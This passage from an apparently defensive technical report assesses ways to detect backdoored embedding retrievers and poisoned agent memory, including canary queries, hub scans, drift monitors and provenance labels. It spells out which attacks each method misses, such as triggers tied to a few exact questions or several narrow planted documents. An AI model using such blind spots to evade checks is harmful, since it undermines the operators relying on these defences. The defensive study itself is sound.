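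Uncompromised embedding models also retrieve different documents for the same query. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) compared the top 50 results of three pairs of embedding models, including BGE and E5, over 100 queries. Agreement was low for every pair and varied widely between queries. Developers train these models on different examples, so the models score similarity somewhat differently. Many documents in a large collection also have almost equal scores, so a tiny difference can reorder them. Low overlap on a single query is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

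The firm needs to know how much disagreement is normal. It could run 999 questions through two models that it trusts, record the overlap for each question, and set the threshold at the lowest value. If the next question resembles the first 999, the overlap between two uncompromised models has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of falling below the threshold. But uncompromised models agree so little that the lowest of the 999 values may well be zero, in which case no overlap could fall below the threshold.

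The normal range also depends on how developers trained the models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets a similar threshold for a detector that inspects parameters. Two clean models crossed that threshold, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

Averaging the overlap by subject is more promising. As an invented example, suppose the overlap is normally 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the backdoor lowers it to 0.10 for questions that name one supplier. The average of 20 such questions has a standard error of 0.20/√20, or about 0.045, so the drop of 0.30 is almost seven standard errors. That would stand out even among a thousand suppliers. But the method works only if the firm groups questions by something close to the trigger. Supplier names are an obvious choice, but Long and colleagues used grammar mistakes as the trigger, and few firms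 would think to group questions by those.

A difference in retrieved results is more informative when the reference model is closer to the one being checked. If the firm compares a model with last month's copy of the same model, on the same index, the lists should match and any change needs an explanation. The original bge-m3 is a looser reference for a specialised version, since fine-tuning is supposed to change the results. Dai and colleagues point out that a clean reference would expose their TrojanRAG retrievers, whose scores fell noticeably on two of three benchmarks. An edit that targets a single question changes ordinary results much less.

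The main drawback is the need for a second index. For the collection of ten million chunks described earlier, this index would take up another 41 gigabytes and cost between $50 and $5,000 to embed. Testing only a sample of questions saves little, because a document can't appear in the reference results unless the reference model has embedded it.

Keyword search is an easier reference to set up because many systems already include it, and it has no trained parameters to corrupt. Adding keyword scores to the ranking barely reduced DisarmRAG's success, but the firm could also raise an alert when the two methods' results differ, which Dai and colleagues didn't test. Such alerts would produce many false alarms, because firms adopt embedding models to find documents that keyword search misses.

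### Canary queries

A canary query is a test question with a known correct result. The firm runs a set of them regularly and checks that the right texts still come back. If a backdoor affects a share p of questions and the firm draws n canaries at random from similar questions, the chance that at least one canary activates it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a backdoor affects one question in 1,000, then 1,000 canaries have a 63% chance of catching it and 3,000 have a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p canaries, where p is the fraction of questions affected. The ordinary word that Xu and colleagues used as a trigger occurs in 0.8% of their TriviaQA questions and 3% of their MuSiQue questions, so a 95% chance would take about 375 canaries for TriviaQA and 100 for MuSiQue.

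A backdoor triggered by a few exact questions almost always escapes detection. Suppose an attacker chooses 25 questions that, with their close paraphrases, make up one in 400,000 of the questions people ask. A set of 3,000 random canary questions has less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

Rerunning the same canaries can show that someone has replaced the model or damaged the index, but it reveals nothing new about an unchanged model. To search for an existing backdoor, the firm needs new questions, which it can choose better than at random. For example, if it has 400 suppliers and asks three questions about each, 1,200 canaries would cover every supplier's name. Three questions per supplier could still miss a backdoor that works only some of the time. If the backdoor succeeds on 40% of the questions that contain the trigger, and the attempts are independent, three questions have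 a 78% chance of catching it (1 − 0.6³).

Uncompromised retrievers also fail some canaries. The version of bge-m3 that EchoesML tuned for Georgian literature missed the right passage for 27% of its test queries. At that rate, 3,000 canaries would produce about 810 failures, and three more caused by a backdoor would be hard to notice. The firm should therefore keep only the canaries that a trusted model gets right. A suspect model may still fail some of these for reasons other than a backdoor, but each failure is worth investigating.

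The searches take almost no effort to run. Most of the work is writing the questions, which would take 100 hours for 3,000 canaries at two minutes each. A language model can do much of this by writing a question about a chosen chunk, and that chunk then serves as the correct result. Somebody also has to update the canaries when the documents change, or an edit such as a new deadline for hotel bills will set off a false alarm.

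### Drift monitors on embeddings

A drift monitor compares recent embeddings with earlier ones. The simplest version tracks the average embedding of users' questions. In the earlier example, adding the supplier's name moves a question's embedding from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.866), a distance of 1. If 0.5% of questions contain the name, the average moves by only 0.005. Chance alone moves the average of 1,000 questions on varied subjects by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03.

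Tests that compare the whole distribution of embeddings can detect smaller shifts. They also raise an alarm when staff start asking about a new topic, such as a new pension scheme, so an alarm alone doesn't show that the model is the cause.

Embedding the same fixed texts every day is a much more sensitive test, because the inputs don't vary. If their embeddings change by more than normal rounding, someone has changed the model, the tokenizer or a setting. The texts don't need to contain the trigger, because training a backdoor usually moves other embeddings slightly too. An altered tokenizer entry is an exception, because it affects only texts that contain the altered word.

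This check is especially useful for a hosted service, where the customer has no model file to hash. It can't show whether a change was malicious or detect a model that was corrupt from the start. Dai and colleagues tested filters on text, and Xu and colleagues tested detectors that look for signs of a backdoor, so calculation is a better guide than their experiments to how well drift monitors would detect either team's attacks.

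### Texts that appear in too many results

In most embedding spaces, a few texts, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Some hubs occur naturally, but attackers can also create them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a single planted item ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

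Their open-source scanner, from Cisco, looks for such items. In the tests, it sampled 10,000 queries, half of them stored items and half cluster centres. It retrieved the 20 nearest items for each query and counted how often each item appeared, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then computed how far each count was from the median, much as Dai and colleagues' outlier filter does for wording.

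The scanner also measures whether an item's appearances come from unrelated subjects:

spread = −Σ p log p / log(number of clusters)

Here p is the share of the item's appearances that come from each cluster of queries. A spread of 1 means the item appears equally often in every cluster, and 0 means all its appearances come from one. Hubs built to attract all kinds of queries scored 0.92, while those aimed at one subject scored 0.06.

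Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. In each collection, nine of the ten highest-scoring items were planted hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a collection of financial texts, the top five items were the five planted hubs. The researchers created these hubs directly as embeddings. An attacker who could only submit text would also have to find wording that produced such an embedding.

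Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. In a test with ten of these planted hubs, 15 harmless hubs and a limit of ten alerts, a scan of the whole collection flagged only harmless hubs. A scan that used only queries on the attacked subject found all ten planted hubs, so a firm would need to scan each subject separately.

To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary passages from MS MARCO. Of these, 99.9% scored 5 or less and none reached 10, whereas the planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. That comparison may be unreliable because the earlier collections were 200 times smaller. A scan that retrieves 20 results for each of 10,000 queries can return at most 200,000 different passages, so at least 80% of the million never appear. The median count and the typical distance from it are then both zero, so the score has to be scaled some other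 way.

A hub scan might work very well against Xu and colleagues' cathedral backdoor, although they didn't try one. Even without the trigger, the cathedral article turned up for about 2% of questions. In a collection of ten million texts with three results per search, the average text appears in 0.00003% of searches, so the article would stand out clearly. An attack on a single question creates no hub, and an attack that promotes a different irrelevant passage each time probably doesn't either. Genuine documents can also be hubs, as the reimbursement rule will be if many employees ask about hotel bills.

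Ahad and colleagues propose a similar check, retrieval concentration monitoring, for agents that share a memory. To affect all the agents, the policy document planted in their attack must appear in the results of queries that have little in common. For each pair of agents' queries, the monitor records the distance between the queries (1 minus their cosine similarity) if both returned the document, and zero otherwise. The document's score is the average over all pairs.

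The 18 planted documents scored between 1.485 and 1.544 and the eight ordinary ones scored zero, so a threshold separated the two groups completely. But eight ordinary documents is a very small sample. A genuine policy on data protection might well be relevant to every agent, and it could then score high too.

The published scores can't all come from the published formula. For three queries scaled to length 1,

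‖q₁ + q₂ + q₃‖² = 3 + 2 × (sum of the three cosines)

The left-hand side can't be negative, so the cosines average at least −0.5 and the distances average at most 1.5. The software probably added the distances instead of averaging them.

A bigger problem is that the chosen threshold, 1.4848, suits documents that reach all three agents. At least 13 of the harmful documents that Ahad and colleagues list reached only two, which would give them roughly a third of the full score. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also flag ordinary documents that two agents share. Ahad and colleagues tried 25 narrower versions of their planted documents, and none escaped the monitor while keeping its effect. They acknowledge that several narrow documents combined could do both.

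### The length and cost of searches

An agent that receives poor results often searches again. Xu and colleagues' attack that prolongs searches had these effects on questions containing the trigger, compared with the same questions without it:

| Setting | Searches | Text accumulated | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | +16% to +25% | +14% to +20% | +6% to +27% |
| Medium | +50% to +72% | +35% to +56% | +47% to +64% |
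| Strongest | +79% to +88% | +81% to +87% | +80% to +126% |

Search length can also reveal attacks that have another purpose, such as the cathedral backdoor, which added almost one search per question.

Overall averages hide this effect too. On TriviaQA, the strongest setting added 1.4 searches to each triggered question. If 0.8% of questions contain the trigger, the overall average rises by only about 0.01 searches (0.008 × 1.4). As with the overlap between two models, the firm would have a much better chance of noticing it if it compared averages by supplier or subject.

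The data is easy to collect, because companies that pay for a language model by the token usually record its use. But difficult questions also need more searches, so a subject that costs more isn't necessarily compromised. There are no extra searches to detect when an assistant always searches once, or when an agent finds plausible payment terms in the wrong contract and stops.

### Tracing a known failure to its cause

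After someone notices harm, an investigator can look for the stored text that caused it. Ahad and colleagues' counterfactual composition testing removes one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the agents. If the harm stops, the test identifies the removed document as the cause. Because language models' outputs vary between runs, each step takes the majority result of three runs.

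The test identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases where the harm recurred reliably. In the other three, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the document was gone. RAGForensics, an earlier tool that judges documents by their content, identified none of the planted documents.

The new test also raised no false alarms in 14 cases without an attack, but with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 19%. These results come from the sixth run of the experiment. Over the six runs, Ahad and colleagues changed the procedure and replaced one document until the results met all three of their targets. Two earlier runs had each produced a false alarm.

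Checking r documents takes 3 + 3r runs of the whole system. This means six runs if the first suspect is the cause, and 276 if the investigator must check all 91 documents in the test store. In a store of millions, it would make sense to start with the documents that the agents retrieved in the session that went wrong. With three agents retrieving three documents each, there are at most nine to check, which takes up to 30 runs.

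If the retriever is corrupted, this test could mislead the firm. Removing the wrong supplier contract might stop the bad payment, but the firm would then blame a genuine document and leave the backdoor in place. A better experiment would keep every document and replace the retriever with a reference model. If the agent then gets the right contract and answers correctly, the original retriever is the most likely cause. Ahad and colleagues didn't test this version, but it needs little beyond the second index that a reference comparison already requires.

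### Recording where memories came from

Content filters have trouble with false documents that look like official policy. When Ahad and colleagues tested A-MemGuard, a defence for agent memory, it caught 7 of 14 planted documents but also blocked 8 of 10 genuine regulatory ones. Their own preventive method, memory-persistent information-flow control, uses a document's origin rather than its content.

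The method requires two changes to the software. When someone uploads a document, the software saves the label "external" with it in the vector store. When an agent retrieves a document with that label, the software removes phrases that specify which data fields a report must include.

FIDES, an earlier system, keeps its labels only until the session ends. FIDES and the persistent label each blocked 99 of 101 harmful attacks in the first session. In the next session, the persistent label blocked 98 and FIDES blocked none. Ahad and colleagues' headline figure of 97.3% also counts nine attacks that never caused harm.

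A separate test gave less consistent results. The method blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, it blocked 13 of 15 attacks with two of the language models but only 1 of 16 with two others. The labels were still in place, but the second pair apparently inferred from the vocabulary of earlier records that reports should include patient identifiers. Removing phrases may also damage genuine documents, because a real rule that every invoice must include a purchase-order identifier is worded much like an attack.

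The label disappears if an agent summarises an external document and saves the summary as its own work. A stricter scheme would give each new memory the lowest trust level of any text that contributed to it:

trust(new memory) = min(trust of its source texts)

Agents that often read outside material would then mark most of their memories as external, and the label would become less and less useful to the firm.

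A fuller provenance record would also identify the embedding model, the time and the texts behind each memory. Five identifiers of 16 bytes, a 32-byte hash of the model and an 8-byte timestamp come to 120 bytes, or about 3% of the 4,096 bytes the embedding occupies. This record wouldn't reveal the firm's backdoor, because the wrong contract is a genuine internal document. But if a canary or an employee exposed the problem, the firm could use the record to find the memories that need review.

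### What each method needs, catches and misses

Canaries and a reference model are probably the best ways to detect a backdoor like the firm's, which returns genuine documents for questions about one supplier, if the test questions cover that supplier. Most of the other methods depend on signs such as planted text, a hub or a longer search, which this attack may not produce.

| Method | Needs | Catches | Misses |
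|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on retrieved text | The retrieved texts | Garbled text and some planted instructions | Fluent planted text; genuine documents in the wrong place |
| Reference model | A trusted model and a second index | Subjects on which the two models disagree unusually often | Backdoors that affect very few questions |
| Canary queries | Questions with known results | Triggers that the questions happen to include | Attacks on a few exact questions |
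| Fixed texts embedded daily | Embeddings saved on an earlier date | A later change of model or settings | A model that was corrupt from the start |
| Hub scans and retrieval concentration | Access to the index and representative queries | One text that appears for many unrelated questions | Attacks on one question, or with a different text each time |
| Search length and cost | Records of each agent's searches | Attacks that make agents search longer | Systems that search once; wrong answers that an agent accepts quickly |
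| Counterfactual removal | Harm that recurs, and repeated runs | The planted text behind a known failure | Harm that nobody has noticed; a faulty retriever |
| Provenance labels | Changes to how the software writes and reads memory | Some instructions from outside sources | Genuine internal texts; summaries that lose the label |
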